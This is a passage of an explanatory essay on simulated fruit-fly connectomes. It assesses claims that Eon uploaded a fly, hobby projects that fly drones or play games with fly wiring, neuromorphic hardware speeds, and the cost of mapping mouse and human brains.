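Mineault looked for the source code behind the September demonstrations and found that most of those he could check do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. Some projects train a flexible controller on top of the connectome. Others use backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, to adjust the model through the connectome itself. In both cases, he argues, the connectome is irrelevant. This is reasonable unless a project includes a shuffled network as a control, since Brunton and colleagues had already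 trained a worm's connectome to walk in a fly's body. Mineault still welcomes the craze because it introduces the public to real neuroscience, and he thinks some of the experiments with more realistic learning may produce useful results.

Smith's Minecraft fly looks more like an animal living in a world. Events in the game stimulate the model, whose activity then influences whether the fly flies, grooms or looks for food. PlayGround.ru reports that neural activity, not a script, directs the flight. The Chinese article *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (虎嗅网, 2026) describes the September experiments as a combination of wiring and rules that people designed. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a network can select an action that a script then carries out, as in Eon's fly.

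Wormuth also gave a simulated fly $100 in bitcoin and let it buy, sell or hold. The fly was briefly about $1 ahead before the price fell. He had not verified how well it trades, according to Hackaday's *Fly Brain Connectome Used To Trade Stocks And Play Games*. Holding $100 in bitcoin through a 1 per cent price rise would have made the same profit.

### Applying the four tests

Eon's fly is the strongest candidate for an upload, so it is the one worth putting through the four tests of an emulation.

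The simulation behaves like a fly, but *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* notes that a script with three rules would produce much the same video: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. NeuroMechFly's developers had already published a video of similar behaviour produced without a connectome. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, explains in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a simulated body that balances and steps by itself can also hide a brain model's failures, because it can turn a noisy or badly timed command into a normal step.

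The second test compares activity inside the model with recordings from living flies. Eon's March account includes no such comparison for the embodied fly. The internal compass would be a good place to start, because biologists know that its activity follows a real fly's turns. Eon could walk its virtual fly in a circle and check for the same pattern.

The brain model does better on the third test, predicting the effects of activating or silencing a neuron. Shiu and colleagues had correctly predicted many such effects on feeding in living flies, but they did so without a simulated body, and the embodied version adds little. If activating DNa02 on the left turns the virtual fly left, that is because Eon's engineers connected that neuron to turning. Silencing cells several steps earlier in the pathway would be more informative, since no engineer has specified how those cells should affect the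 legs.

The last test is whether the simulated fly can handle new situations, and the video shows hardly any. The fly meets dust, then food. The Carboncopies Foundation suspects that the environment allows only one correct action at each moment, in which case no one could tell whether the brain model is choosing anything. Eon could test this by offering dust and sugar together, or by offering sugar to a fly that has just eaten. A real fly's response would depend partly on how hungry it was, but the model doesn't simulate hunger. The Beat Saber fly fails this test, since its author says it can't cope with a second track.

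### Could it be a partial upload?

Andregg told The Verge that uploading has "different levels" and isn't binary. There is a decent case for putting Eon's fly on the lowest level. Its wiring comes from a real animal, the model includes nearly the whole brain, and activity in that brain helps select what the body does. The brain model also comes close to Zanichelli and colleagues' "minimal brain emulation", although its neurons are identical and that standard requires diverse cell types. Mineault observes that flies' brains are similar to one another and that wiring determines more of their function than it does in the mammalian cortex, where learning matters more. A copy of the wiring may therefore capture more of a fly than of a mouse.

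A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued that a large brain might tolerate crude model neurons, because artificial networks keep working after engineers prune them, add noise or round off their numbers, and brains evolved to work in noisy conditions. Another commenter replied that random errors tend to cancel out, but a missing signalling pathway can push the whole system into a different state.

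The fly models partly support both. Shiu and colleagues' model made nearly all the same predictions after they strengthened every synapse and adjusted the sensory input to match, whereas tiny changes ruined the memory of Yad and Nabila's compass networks. Tolerance to noise also would not restore a signal that a model leaves out, such as the neuropeptides that Usnea cells seem to use. Robustness evidently depends on the circuit and on which behaviour the modeller measures, so nobody can assume it for a whole brain.

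Calling the fly a partial upload also stretches the word too far. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that, by that standard, every model that uses anatomical wiring data is a partial upload, including Shiu and colleagues' model before Eon gave it a body. The word would then no longer distinguish the goal researchers are trying to reach from the models they already have.

More fundamentally, Eon's model doesn't contain an individual fly. Every synapse has the same strength, so anything the original fly had learned through changes in synaptic strength is missing. The visual system uses averaged wiring and trained parameters. The body comes from a scan of another fly, because nobody scanned the body of the fly whose brain FlyWire mapped.

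Eon built an embodied simulation in which a real wiring diagram helps determine which of a few ready-made behaviours the simulated fly performs, so it is wrong to call it an upload, even a partial one. The work was worth doing, and neuroscientists would probably have objected little if Eon had described it as a simulation of this kind.

### Could a simulated fly suffer?

Andregg, who called Eon's fly "a real uploaded animal", also said that nobody knows what it experiences and that the company takes the possibility of experience seriously. In September, one Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly. Mineault, who reported the remark, flatly denies that virtual fly brains are conscious. Wormuth told the New York Times that he doesn't believe his flies are conscious either, though he finds the question interesting because something similar may one day exist for the human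 brain. According to 虎嗅网, participants in the September craze say that the flies feel nothing because they are only calculations based on wiring and human-made rules. Those rules are a good reason not to read feelings into the games, since a programmer decided what each signal would do. Whether the network itself could feel anything is still unsettled, because scientists don't agree on what makes a brain conscious. But there is very little evidence of suffering. The "punishment" in Doomfly is a pulse to two model neurons that changes the strength of some connections, and nobody has shown that this amounts to pain.

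## Could a simulated insect brain run a useful or a dangerous machine?

Eon's fly and the game-playing flies controlled only images on a screen, but a program that controls a video game character can also send commands to a motor. In September 2026, a hobbyist reported using the male fly's wiring to fly a real drone. Whether such machines could be useful or dangerous depends on how much of the control comes from the wiring and whether ordinary software already does the job better.

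Engineers can simulate an insect's whole connectome, including thousands of neurons whose functions nobody knows, and connect the simulation to a machine. Alternatively, they can work out how the insect solves one problem and write that solution into an ordinary program, without simulating any of its neurons.

### Borrowing a trick

Motion detection is a good example of a solution that engineers can borrow. In the 1950s Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt worked out from experiments on beetles how two neighbouring light sensors, A and B, could tell which way something is moving. Their detector delays one sensor's signal by a time d, multiplies it by the other's current signal, and subtracts the mirror image:

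R(t) = A(t − d) B(t) − B(t − d) A(t)

If a bright spot crosses sensor A and reaches sensor B after the delay, the first product is 1 and the second is 0, so R is 1. If the spot moves the other way, R is −1, and if a flash hits both sensors at once, R is 0. A robot with many such detectors can use them to detect when it is drifting or turning.

Another borrowed solution is path integration, which ants and bees use to get home. The animal keeps a running sum of its movements, so after walking 3 metres east and 4 metres north it knows that home is 5 metres away, roughly to the south-west. Small errors in each step add up, so insects also steer by remembered views.

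*Visual route following for tiny autonomous robots* (van Dijk, De Wagter and de Croon, 2024) describes a 56-gram drone that uses this combination. On the way out, the drone stored heavily compressed panoramic images and its estimate of how far apart they were. On the way back, it used its motion estimate to get close to each stored place, then compared its view with the stored image to cancel the accumulated error. It followed routes of up to 100 metres using less than 20 bytes of memory per metre.

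Connectomes may supply more such ideas. Carlos Ribeiro, whose team contributed to the male map, says in Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* that the fly computes with few neurons and little energy, and that its architecture could suggest principles for more efficient artificial systems.

### Two numbers from a fly

In *FlyCNS*, Zhang, Lin and Lu (2026) tried to take such a principle directly from BANC, the female fly's map. They gave a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, a separate controller for each leg and a coordinator for the whole body. The leg controllers send messages to the coordinator, and it sends messages back to them. Sending all eight messages takes 8,224 bits per control step. If a message doesn't arrive, the receiver reuses the last one. The robot learned how to move, what to put in the messages and when to send them through reinforcement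 learning.

The fly contributed only a preferred split between upward and downward messages. Zhang and colleagues made one table of the connections from leg sensors to ascending neurons and another of the connections from descending neurons to leg motor neurons. For each table they calculated the effective rank, r, which measures how many independent patterns the connections can carry. Here it lies between 1 and 3. The preferred upward share was

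r_up / (r_up + r_down) = 0.554

During training, a small penalty nudged the robot towards sending 55.4 per cent of its messages up and 44.6 per cent down.

The table shows how closely the robot followed commanded speeds and turns, where 1 is perfect. The last three controllers trained under the tightest message budget.

| Controller | Tracking score | Bits per step |
|---|---|---|
| One central controller | 0.933 | No messages needed |
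| Separate legs, every message sent | 0.934 | 8,224 |
| FlyCNS | 0.882 | 1,823 |
| Messages on a fixed schedule | 0.547 | 2,090 |
| Generic learned routing | 0.436 | 2,091 |

FlyCNS cut communication by 78 per cent while losing about 6 per cent of its tracking score, and it did far better than the two other methods that used a similar amount of communication. With simpler, scripted commands, its lead over the fixed schedule was smaller, at 0.882 to 0.840.

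The fly may have had little to do with this. The penalty is so weak that an even split between up and down would have added only 0.00006 to the quantity that training minimises. At the tightest message budget, the trained robot sent 44 per cent of its traffic up and 56 per cent down, roughly the reverse of the fly's proportions. The penalty could still have helped early in training, but Zhang and colleagues report no version of FlyCNS without it. They also tightened the message budget gradually as FlyCNS learned, which could explain much of its advantage if they did not train the rival controllers the same way.

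The limit on communication was also artificial. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the Go1's wiring is overloaded, and a builder without that problem could use the central controller, which tracked better. FlyCNS is a promising design for robots whose parts can exchange only a few messages, but it doesn't yet show that the fly's numbers matter.

### What kept the drone level?

According to SecurityLab's *Мухе дали камеру и четыре мотора* (2026), a Russian news report, a hobbyist who goes by SpikeCalls connected a simulation of the male fly's whole connectome, with 166,700 neurons, to a camera and a small four-propeller drone. The camera watches a person's hand. An open palm makes the drone rise, a fist makes it hold its height, and a lowered hand brings it down.

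SpikeCalls says the simulation itself produces the thrust command, with no separate flight logic and no stored responses to gestures. He also says he did not tune a PID controller, the standard device for keeping a machine at a set value. A PID controller corrects an error according to its size, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. SpikeCalls has published a video and an explanation, but nobody has independently checked the system, so it is not known what stabilised the aircraft.

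If SpikeCalls's description is right, the fly model almost certainly did not keep the drone level. A hovering drone that tips slightly starts to slide sideways, and nothing pushes it back upright unless something senses the tilt and changes the speed of individual propellers. He says the model's only outside input is the camera, which is pointed at a hand, so the model cannot detect when the drone tips.

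Height is a similar problem. About 11 seconds into the video, the drone holds its height for a while without visible corrections by the person. If its thrust were just 1 per cent greater than its weight, it would rise about 44 centimetres in three seconds:

½ × 0.01 × 9.81 × 3² ≈ 0.44 m

Either the thrust matched the weight remarkably closely or something else was correcting the height. Many small drones come with a factory-tuned flight controller that levels them using built-in motion sensors. If this one did, SpikeCalls could truthfully say that he had tuned nothing. A log of the commands sent to each motor, together with the drone's own software settings, would show which explanation is right.

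The model therefore probably had to turn three hand positions into three levels of thrust. Even for that, SecurityLab notes, a person decided which neurons receive the image and how their activity becomes a command. The person in front of the camera also decides when the drone goes up or down.

Phillips (2015) reported in *Green Brain Project Uses Digital Bee Brain to Fly a Drone* that scientists had simulated the part of a bee's brain that handles vision and connected it to a drone.

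### Walking machines and simulated aircraft

A better-documented machine uses the same male connectome and does send information from the body back to the brain. boat.horse's *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a webcam that supplies the model's vision and a small Strandbeest, a walking machine whose linked rods turn a motor's rotation into steps. The program converts the activity of the left and right leg motor neurons into two motor speeds. Motion sensors on the machine then stimulate the model's balance organs, and the measured motor speeds stimulate its sense of leg position.

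This is a real closed loop, but the fly's wiring doesn't have to generate the leg movements, because the rods fix the path of each foot. Two numbers are enough to drive the machine forwards or turn it, and a programmer could produce them with a joystick. To show that the wiring contributes something, the builder could give the machine a task, such as keeping away from approaching objects, and compare its performance with the real connectome and with a shuffled one.

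The project *Fly Connectome Echo State Network for Drone Control* uses the fly's wiring as a reservoir in a simulated drone. Brunton and colleagues suspected that the worm's wiring played the same role in their fly. The project scales all the connections down by the same factor, enough for old inputs to fade away, and otherwise leaves them fixed. If the slowest-fading pattern keeps 90 per cent of its strength at each step, 12 per cent is left after 20 steps (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). A formula then finds the output weights that best reproduce a set of recorded flights along circular paths.

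The network receives 12 numbers describing the drone's current state and produces four: the desired speeds forwards, sideways and upwards, and the desired rate of turn. A separate system has to convert these into propeller speeds. The project's description gives no figures for flight error and no comparison with a random reservoir, so it provides no evidence that a fly's wiring suits this job better than any other wiring.

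Most of the September hobbyists weren't trying to build useful controllers. Mark Unthank, a software developer whose simulated fly parked a car after hundreds of failed attempts, told the New York Times that the usual goal is "what's the dumbest thing we can make it do" (story carried by Business Standard).

### Replacing muscles with motors

A roboticist who wants to use a fly's wiring needs to know whether it still works when motors replace the muscles it evolved with. Muñoz Arias tested this in simulation with the resistance reflex, in which the leg pushes back when bent. He kept each connectome fixed and sent its motor neurons' spikes to four kinds of actuator (the part that turns a command into force). The actuators were a simple source of torque, a motor with a spring in series, a pair of artificial muscles that can only pull, and a geared electric motor.

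He varied properties such as stiffness and top speed, and built bodies with motors on some joints and muscles on others, which gave 20 settings for each connectome. The reflex counted as surviving if the joints typically moved less than 90 per cent as far with the actuators on as with them off, and if movement fell in at least four of the eight combinations of joint and direction. It survived in all 20 settings with the male's wiring and in 19 with the female's.

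The reflex failed in only one configuration, which had electric motors on the joints between the two long leg segments and muscles everywhere else. It worked again with electric motors on every joint, so Muñoz Arias suspects that the mismatch between neighbouring joints caused the failure, not the motor.

The figure of 39 out of 40 depends on which settings he included. In earlier tests with the spring-loaded motor, increasing the damping, which makes the spring respond slowly, eventually abolished the reflex with both connectomes. The threshold of 90 per cent is also lenient. Still, the result is more encouraging for robotics than anything in the drone video, because the wiring did a specific job, without training, on hardware it had never been connected to.

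Walking still needed NeuroMechFly's controller, and with that in charge, speed depended on how fast the actuators could respond:

| Actuator | Speed, female wiring (mm/s) | Speed, male wiring (mm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple torque source | 11.1 | 14.0 |
| Artificial muscle pair | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Geared electric motor | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Faster electric motor | 10.0 | 11.9 |

The slower actuators did about half as much mechanical work per millimetre. These tests did not use the leg motor neurons, so the speeds reflect only the controller and the hardware.

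The division of labour was the same in flight. A trained controller kept the body in the air, and stimulating the descending neuron DNa04 on one side turned the fly towards that side at about 400 degrees per second with either map. But none of the descending neurons Muñoz Arias used for steering responded when something disturbed the body. He recommends that builders of a synthetic fly take commands and reflexes from the connectome and engineer the rest.

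### How fast can a chip run a fly?

A controller also has to keep up with the machine it controls. On an ordinary processor, a whole-fly simulation usually runs several times slower than a living fly, but specialised chips have matched the fly's speed.

In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), Wang, Theilman and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran Shiu and colleagues' model of the FlyWire brain on Intel's Loihi 2. This neuromorphic chip has many small processing cores that, like neurons, send a message only when there is a spike to transmit. The model's 140,000 neurons fit onto 12 chips.

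Memory was the main difficulty. Each core has 128 kilobytes for connections, but some fly neurons receive input from over 10,000 others. The team noticed that many inputs to a neuron have exactly the same strength. If 2,000 neurons each add +1 to a target, the core can store that instruction once for all 2,000. Sharing cut the largest list from 10,356 entries to 165. This works only while the connections stay fixed, so a simulated fly that learned from experience would lose much of the saving.

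In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) fitted the larger male connectome onto a single FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure. The neurons' states would have needed 6.83 million bits of fast memory, but the chip has only 6.27 million, so Ye compressed each state from 41 bits to 24. A model neuron stays silent for 2.2 milliseconds after a spike, and the spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to arrive, so each neuron has at most one spike in transit. To save more space, the chip stores one short record for that spike and looks up its thousands of targets when it is due.

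The table gives the time each system needs to simulate one second of a fly's life. Anything below one second is faster than real time.

| Hardware | Map | Time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, in Wang and colleagues' tests | FlyWire | 4.4 to 14 s |
| 12 Loihi 2 chips | FlyWire | 0.05 to 5.8 s |
| One FPGA | MaleCNS | 0.87 s on average |
| Desktop graphics card, in boat.horse's walking machine | MaleCNS | About 0.7 s |

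The ranges are wide because a neuromorphic chip slows down as more neurons fire. Loihi 2 was 82 times as fast as the ordinary processor in a test of the sugar response, which involves only 0.3 per cent of the neurons. When every neuron fired 5 times a second on average, the chips took 0.95 seconds to simulate one second of activity. At 40 times a second they took 5.8 seconds and were only 2.4 times as fast as the ordinary processor.

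The FPGA can also fall behind when the scene is bright. It finished all 2,000 of its main tests on time, but a completely white image took 8 per cent longer than real time on average. Such delays would be a problem in an aircraft. Ye leaves both the delays and the control of robots to future work.

Both papers report speed but not power consumption, so neither supports a claim that a fly model would save a drone's battery. Ribeiro's point about low energy use applies to the living fly, whose neurons compute with their own chemistry. A chip that simulates those neurons must use energy to calculate what each one would do.

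### A fast network can still be a poor controller

The speed of a simulation doesn't show what the network can do. In most of their speed tests, Wang and colleagues weakened the synapses until they had almost no effect, which kept the activity steady but meant the neurons fired at random. The chips handled this meaningless activity just as they would useful activity.

Ye's test has the same limitation. He fed the model images of handwritten digits and trained a simple readout on the activity of 554 neurons, which named 86.9 per cent of the digits correctly. A simple readout trained on the images themselves usually gets about 92 per cent, so the fly's wiring probably made the task slightly harder. Ye used the digits to check that compression had not changed the model's answers, and none of the 10,000 answers changed.

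Conventional controllers are much further ahead in flight. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues described Swift, a drone that flew using its own camera and motion sensors and won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift had trained for only one course, but it had to solve problems such as staying stable and correcting its path at high speed, which the connectome models leave to a stand-in controller. It did so three years before anyone flew a drone with the male fly's wiring.

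The comparison is just as lopsided within Muñoz Arias's experiments. Flybody's flight network, which has fewer than 800 units and a ready-made wing beat, kept his simulated fly in the air, while about 160,000 connectome neurons could not. Training explains most of the difference, because nobody had adjusted the connectome for flight, but an engineer choosing a controller would still take the small network.

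### Would a fly brain make a machine more dangerous?

People already worry about autonomous drones and weapons. The fly connectome itself would add to the danger only if a model built from it could control a vehicle, offered something that existing autopilots lack, and was harder for people to direct or inspect.

In demonstrations so far, a connectome has supplied simple commands, such as a speed for each side of a walking machine or a turn for a simulated fly, while another system handled balance and coordination. None has shown a connectome stabilising a real aircraft or choosing a route to a goal, so a mission that required either would depend on conventional software.

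An advantage over existing autopilots is even harder to find. A fly brain is tiny, but the models need 12 research chips, an FPGA board or a desktop graphics card, and no one has shown that they use less power than an ordinary flight controller. Robustness is the most appealing possibility, since living flies cope with gusts and damaged wings, but the models lack that skill. Muñoz Arias added simulated halteres, the small beating organs that flies use as gyroscopes, but they did not correct a disturbance in free flight. The reflex that survived a change of motors shows useful tolerance, but Yad and Nabila's trained compass networks failed after a 1 per cent change in their connections.

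A connectome is in some ways easier to direct and inspect than an ordinary trained network, because many of its neurons have names and known effects, while the network's units have no such labels. An operator who wants the simulated fly to turn left can stimulate the left DNa04 neuron. An engineer can also record every spike, silence any cell and run the same moment again.

But knowing where each neuron is doesn't explain what the network will do. In the male fly, signals from the halteres drive the muscles that power the wings. Muñoz Arias traced the route and found that removing the output of one type of relay neuron lowered the activity of one group of flight motor neurons by 16 per cent. Removing three relays together lowered it by 31 per cent. The signal evidently spreads over many cells, so an inspector couldn't find one component responsible for it. Training makes inspection harder,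 because in a controller such as FlyGM, with learned properties for every neuron and trained networks at both ends, the biological labels explain much less.

Zhang and colleagues point to earlier biologically inspired controllers that were designed to be compact and easier to interpret. Borrowing from nervous systems can therefore make a machine more transparent, if engineers borrow a small, well-understood circuit.

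There is no good argument that the models create a new danger, mainly because they offer no demonstrated advantage. Someone who wanted to cause harm with a drone would get better control from existing software, whose risks are the same whether or not anyone simulates flies. A more realistic concern is an unreliable machine near people. A harmless striped drum, for example, usually set off the male model's take-off signal. A builder who trusted such a network because it came from a real animal could easily put it in charge of something it can't handle. boat.horse's walking machine sensibly guards against one kind of failure by stopping its motors if no command arrives for half a second.

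A single flight test with proper controls could change this assessment. The connectome would have to receive the aircraft's own motion data and set the speed of each propeller, with published code showing that nothing else stabilised the aircraft. It would also have to recover from gusts better than a rewired network trained in the same way, and at least match a conventional controller with the same weight and power use. This result would show that the fly's wiring adds something to a flying machine, and it would become much more urgent to find out how well people can direct and inspect that wiring.

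## How far is it from a fly to a mouse or a human?

Engineers can run a fly's whole wiring diagram on one chip in roughly real time, but nobody has mapped the wiring or recorded the activity of any mammal's whole brain. A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's but about 10,000 times the volume, so there is roughly 20 times as much tissue to image and trace per neuron.

The table compares the records so far with what a whole brain would need. Its figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026).

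| Task | Record so far | Whole mouse brain | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping every synapse | About 1 mm³ in each species | About 440 mm³ | About 1.2 million mm³ |
| Recording single neurons at once | About 1 million (mouse), 100 (human) | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Computing with simple model neurons | 86 billion neurons, at least 65 times slower than real time | 1–2 terabytes of memory | 1–3 petabytes of memory |

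### Mapping: the price of proofreading

The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse brain comes from the visual cortex and holds about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain. By January 2025 people had proofread just over 1,700 of its axons. The human sample came from epilepsy surgery and has about 16,000 cells. Proofreaders had finished 104 of them when the data were released.

In 2023 the British research charity Wellcome estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. According to Schons, it put imaging at $200–300 million and proofreading at $7–21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would run for five years, and the whole project could take 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates the labour at about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time.

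E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit developing a rival method, says proofreading accounts for more than 95 per cent of the cost. It puts imaging at $300 million, and aligning the images and tracing the cells at $800 million. With those figures, proofreading would make up 86 per cent of the total if it cost $7 billion, and would have to cost $21 billion to reach 95 per cent.

Wellcome's cost range is $100–300 per neuron when divided by 70 million neurons. The labour is 2.9 hours per neuron, assuming 2,000 working hours a year, compared with about half an hour in the adult fly.

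Even 2.9 hours may be too low. Schons writes that a large mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, and estimates that proofreading a rodent neuron costs about $1,000. At that rate, the whole mouse brain would cost $70 billion. The average is probably lower than these figures, because about three quarters of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum and most of those are tiny, but nobody has proofread enough of a mouse brain to know.

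Software has since changed the estimate more than anything else. In May 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program that learned from thousands of finished reconstructions what real neurons look like. When it considers joining two fragments, it scores how plausible the result would be and rejects bad joins that a person would otherwise have to catch. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold and handles 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. These two figures give somewhat different answers for a mouse:

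| Basis | Person-years | Time per neuron | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome's 2023 estimate | 100,000 | 2.9 hours | $100–300 |
| The same estimate, cut 80-fold | 1,250 | 2 minutes | $1.25–3.75 |
| PATHFINDER's hourly rate, applied to 440 mm³ | 3,300 | 6 minutes | $3–10 |

The last row assumes that the rate is per hour of human work and that a person-year costs what Wellcome's figures imply. Proofreading would then cost between $90 million and $700 million. That would be a huge improvement, but no one has yet confirmed it on a finished brain. In the male fly project, automated proofreading with a different program saved less than a tenth of the human labour.

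Newer imaging methods could also replace the electron microscope. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak tissue in a polymer that swells and pulls the tissue's parts far enough apart for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a team that enlarged mouse cortex 16-fold and imaged a million cubic micrometres in 6.5 hours, finely enough to trace every neuron. A whole mouse brain has 440,000 times that volume, so imaging it at the same speed would take one microscope about 326 years, or 65 microscopes about five years.

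Expanded tissue also keeps its proteins, so researchers can stain it to see which receptors a synapse has. E11 Bio uses the preserved proteins to label cells. It makes neurons produce random combinations of 18 proteins, and each cell's combination works like a barcode that lets software match the cell's pieces across a gap. In a block of mouse hippocampus, about 1/44,000 of the brain, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as labelling in one colour.

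Schons concludes that a mouse connectome is now possible in about five years for $100 million, though later in the same essay he puts the cost of the first one in the "low hundreds of millions". The higher figure fits the arithmetic better. Current projects are much smaller. American laboratories are trying to map pieces of up to 10 cubic millimetres, about 2 per cent of a mouse brain. Cuts to federal research funding seem to have hit one of the largest efforts in early 2025.

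Even with the 80-fold saving, a human brain would need about 1.5 million person-years of proofreading, and that is if each neuron took no longer than a mouse's. Imaging the whole brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds. Zanichelli and colleagues put the raw data at 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Google Research gives a lower figure, up to one zettabyte, but calls even that beyond existing technology.

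### Recording: why light stops short

Researchers can map dead tissue slowly, but they have to record a living brain while it works. The method that reaches the most cells makes active neurons glow and films them through a microscope. But brain tissue scatters light, and the losses multiply with depth. If half the light is scattered every 0.15 millimetres, about a thousandth remains unscattered at 1.5 millimetres and a millionth at 3 millimetres. A brighter laser makes up for some of this loss but soon heats the tissue.

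In practice, microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. That covers much of the cortex but almost nothing beneath it. Within that layer, one team has filmed up to a million neurons at once, about 1.4 per cent of the brain's neurons, while the mouse's head was fixed in place.

The team took two pictures a second, far too slow to detect individual spikes. Schons sets the requirement at 200 samples a second, so a full mouse recording would need 14 billion measurements per second. The record-setting recording made two million, or one seven-thousandth of that. Faster methods record fewer cells. Sensors that respond directly to voltage have followed just over 300 neurons at 400 pictures a second. Fine electrode probes can follow a few thousand neurons anywhere in the brain, but they damage tissue when inserted.

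Eleven laboratories pooled recordings from 547 probe insertions in 115 mice, all doing the same task, and covered 267 brain areas. The pooled recordings show what each area tends to do, but they can't show how all the neurons in one brain acted at the same moment.

In humans, surgeons can insert a probe during an operation and record up to about 100 neurons for 10 to 20 minutes. The optical methods can't be used in humans because they require genetic changes to the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues think complete single-neuron recordings of a human brain will stay "permanently out of reach".

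Researchers emulating a mammal will therefore have to predict what most neurons do from their structure and molecules. They could learn how in fish and flies, or in small blocks of mouse cortex. The mapped cubic millimetre is valuable for this because the same team had filmed about 75,000 neurons in that mouse's visual cortex before slicing it. A method for making these predictions doesn't exist yet, and of everything a mouse emulation needs, it is the hardest to put a date on.

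### Computing: large models with borrowed wiring

Computing is the closest to ready. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for a simple model neuron, or 1 to 2 terabytes for a mouse. Seven of today's largest graphics processors could hold that much, and Schons suggests about 20 to run the model. The two sources' estimates of the speed needed differ, at 0.1 and 5 to 10 quadrillion operations per second, but a supercomputer can reach either speed. Moving data between memory and processors is a bigger problem than arithmetic.

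The most detailed large model so far represents the whole mouse cortex. A Japanese and American team ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer capable of over 400 quadrillion operations per second. University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes almost ten million neurons in 86 regions, connected by 26 billion synapses. The model represents each neuron as a branching tree of hundreds of compartments, whereas most fly models represent each neuron as a single point. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that Fugaku needed up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, and that models this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

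The team based the cells and the broad pathways on measurements from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and of connections between regions. It couldn't do the same for individual synapses, because no one has mapped them outside small samples. The model therefore has roughly the right kinds of neurons in the right places, with connections that are plausible on average. It has no plasticity, no neuromodulators and little sensory input. The animation in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows a cortex at rest. Arkhipov said that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

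Models at human scale assume even more.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Seconds to simulate one second | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex (Fugaku, 2025) | 9–10 million | 26 billion | 32 | Databases of cells and pathways |
| Human cerebellum (K computer, 2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 578 | Anatomical averages |
| Whole human brain (Fudan University, 2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65–119 | Brain scans |

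The Fudan team used 14,012 graphics processors and simulated about five minutes of brain time. They estimated the wiring from scans that divide the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide, each holding about two million neurons on average. The simulated neurons have fewer than 600 synapses each, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, according to Schons. After the team tuned the model to match the scanner's signal, its activity correlated with that signal at 0.75 across the cortex. Because of this tuning, and because the signal averages over huge numbers of cells, the correlation is only weak evidence that any single neuron is simulated accurately.

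Futurism reports that researchers at Jülich in Germany are preparing a larger effort and have shown that a spiking network can be scaled up on the JUPITER supercomputer to 20 billion neurons, the number in the human cortex. The computers will probably be ready well before a human wiring diagram is available to run on them.

### A mammal is not a bigger fly

More microscopes and processors would close part of the gap, but mammals lack some of the features that make the fly brain easier to model. Flies' brains are much alike, while experience changes the wiring of a mouse's brain throughout its life. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that modeling learning and memory would therefore require mapping several mice, which is too expensive even for small pieces of brain.

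The fly also lets biologists check a model one cell type at a time, as Shiu and colleagues did with their feeding model. A cell type in the male fly has only 14 neurons on average. The best-known model of rat cortex has 4.2 million neurons in 60 types, defined by shape, an average of 70,000 per type. Finer categories would shrink the groups, but neurons of one type in the visual cortex still respond to different things depending on their inputs, so silencing them all at once tests the wiring only coarsely. Researchers can aim light at single neurons in a mouse, but only near the surface of the brain.

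Individual variation may matter less for general function than for memory. Another group trained an artificial network on recordings from the visual cortex of eight mice watching films. When they kept the network's core fixed and retrained only its input and output stages for a new mouse, it predicted that mouse's neural activity better than a network trained on that mouse alone. Mice evidently process images in similar ways, so a generic mouse model could be useful even if it matched no particular mouse. Mice are also easier to model than flies in one respect, because biologists know the electrical properties of mouse neurons much better than those of fly neurons, which are hard to record from with electrodes.

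### What happened to the last promises

Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, and in a 2009 TED talk he said that a human brain could be built within ten years. The project's most significant recent model, which its researchers described in 2024, covers 36 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex. It has 4.2 million neurons, or one for every 20,000 in a human brain.

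Blue Brain started before large connectomes existed, so its researchers inferred the wiring. They placed computer-generated neurons in a virtual block of cortex, formed synapses wherever branches came close enough, then pruned them until their density matched experimental measurements. Where data on juvenile rats were missing, they used data from mice or adult animals. The model reproduced some recorded activity and the effect of switching off chosen neurons, but this doesn't establish that the wiring is right. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac criticised the method for producing a brain that is realistically connected only "in the statistical sense". The same objection applies to the Fugaku model.

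Markram also helped to launch the European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023. Futurism wrote that it "fell largely flat". That is a fair judgement of its promise to simulate a human brain, but the project left working tools. In EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite*, Markus Diesmann credits the project with long-term support for NEST, a widely used program for simulating networks of neurons. Diesmann, who now leads the Jülich effort, is not a neutral judge.

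Markram missed his deadline mainly because he lacked data. The necessary wiring maps and recordings of neural activity are still missing, although the supercomputers he needed are now more or less available. This is a reason to be suspicious of forecasts based on the growth of computing power.

### Who forecasts what

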